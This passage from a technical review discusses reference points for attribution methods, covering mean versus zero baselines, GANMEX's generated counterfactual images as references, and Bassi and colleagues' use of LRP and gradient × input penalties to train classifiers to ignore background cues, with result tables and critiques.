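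In this test, zero-reference methods estimated non-linear effects less accurately when the data were not centred at zero, and using the mean as the reference corrected this. This agrees with the input-shift experiments, in which the encoding determined what zero stood for.

The mean also outperformed zero on the photographs that Kim and colleagues tested. Morasso and colleagues cite a comparison by Arras and colleagues in which both a mean image and mean colour values outperformed zero. The mean's advantage over zero is therefore one of the more consistent findings, although the results of the text study favoured zero. The simulations cover only independent features without interactions, so they can't show how a reference performs when one feature's effect depends on another.

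### A generated image of another class

Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, look for a reference point for explaining why a classifier assigned an input to one class rather than a particular other class. They train an image generator to turn the input into a realistic image of the other class with as few changes as possible. During training, they use the classifier under study to check whether the result belongs to that class. For example, when the input is a 0 and the other class is 6, the generator keeps the C-shaped stroke, erases the top right and closes the lower loop.

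Their main numerical test uses images made by pasting objects onto background scenes, with each combination of object and scene as a separate class. When two classes differ only in the object or only in the scene, the attributions should fall on the part that differs. The score is the average attribution size in the area the classes share divided by the average in the area where they differ, so lower is better.

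| Reference for integrated gradients | Different object | Different scene |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training image of the other class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| Random training images of the other class | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| Generated image | 0.459 | 1.027 |

Using the generated image as the reference gives the best results in both columns. But when only the scene differs, the attributions are still slightly stronger on the shared object than on the scene. With a zero reference, they are more than twice as strong on the object.

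This test needs no replacement value, but it has its own bias. Integrated gradients gives zero attribution wherever the generated image equals the input, so using a generator that leaves the shared area unchanged is enough to improve the score.

When Shih and colleagues also randomised a digit classifier's weights layer by layer, the digit's shape disappeared from the map only with GANMEX references. But the generated reference changed along with the classifier, which could explain much of the change in the map. When they used a generator trained without the classifier, the references and the maps hardly changed.

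### Maps as training signals

Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, trained classifiers to ignore image backgrounds by penalising either LRP or gradient × input attributions outside the object. They also added a triangle, circle or square to the background of the training images, and the shape revealed the class. A classifier that relies on the shape does worse when the shape is missing, and worse still when it indicates the wrong class.

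The table shows F1 scores averaged over the classes:

| Task | Shapes in test images | No penalty | Gradient × input penalty | LRP penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial attributes | None | 0.641 | 0.499 | 0.807 |
| Facial attributes | Misleading | 0.398 | 0.503 | 0.807 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | None | 0.434 | 0.544 | 0.775 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Misleading | 0.195 | 0.417 | 0.775 |
| Dog breeds | None | 0.419 | 0.545 | 0.553 |
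| Dog breeds | Misleading | 0.071 | 0.545 | 0.548 |

On faces, the LRP penalty works about as well as training on images without shapes, which gives 0.802. The classifier trained with the gradient × input penalty scores near 0.50 in every test, so it also ignores the shapes, but it performs the actual task poorly. On the X-rays, misleading shapes still affect this classifier.

Bassi and colleagues attribute the difference between the two penalties to noise in the gradient × input maps of deep networks. The results fit this explanation, because the penalties tie on the dog photographs, where the network has 19 layers, and differ widely on the other two tasks, where it has 121. But the datasets also differ in size and difficulty, so depth may not be the only cause.

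These results show that LRP can be a much better training signal, but they don't show that it explains the network more accurately. Training can reduce a penalty on a map only if the map changes smoothly enough, and a noisy map can change too abruptly even if it correctly describes the network at each input.

The experiment doesn't isolate the reference point either. The gradient × input penalty amounts to LRP-0, while the LRP penalty uses the epsilon rule, with the zᴮ rule for the pixels. These rules change the reference points, but the epsilon rule also makes the maps less noisy, and the zᴮ rule lets the penalty affect background pixels with a value of zero. Separating these effects would require training the same network with a single backward rule and varying only the reference point.
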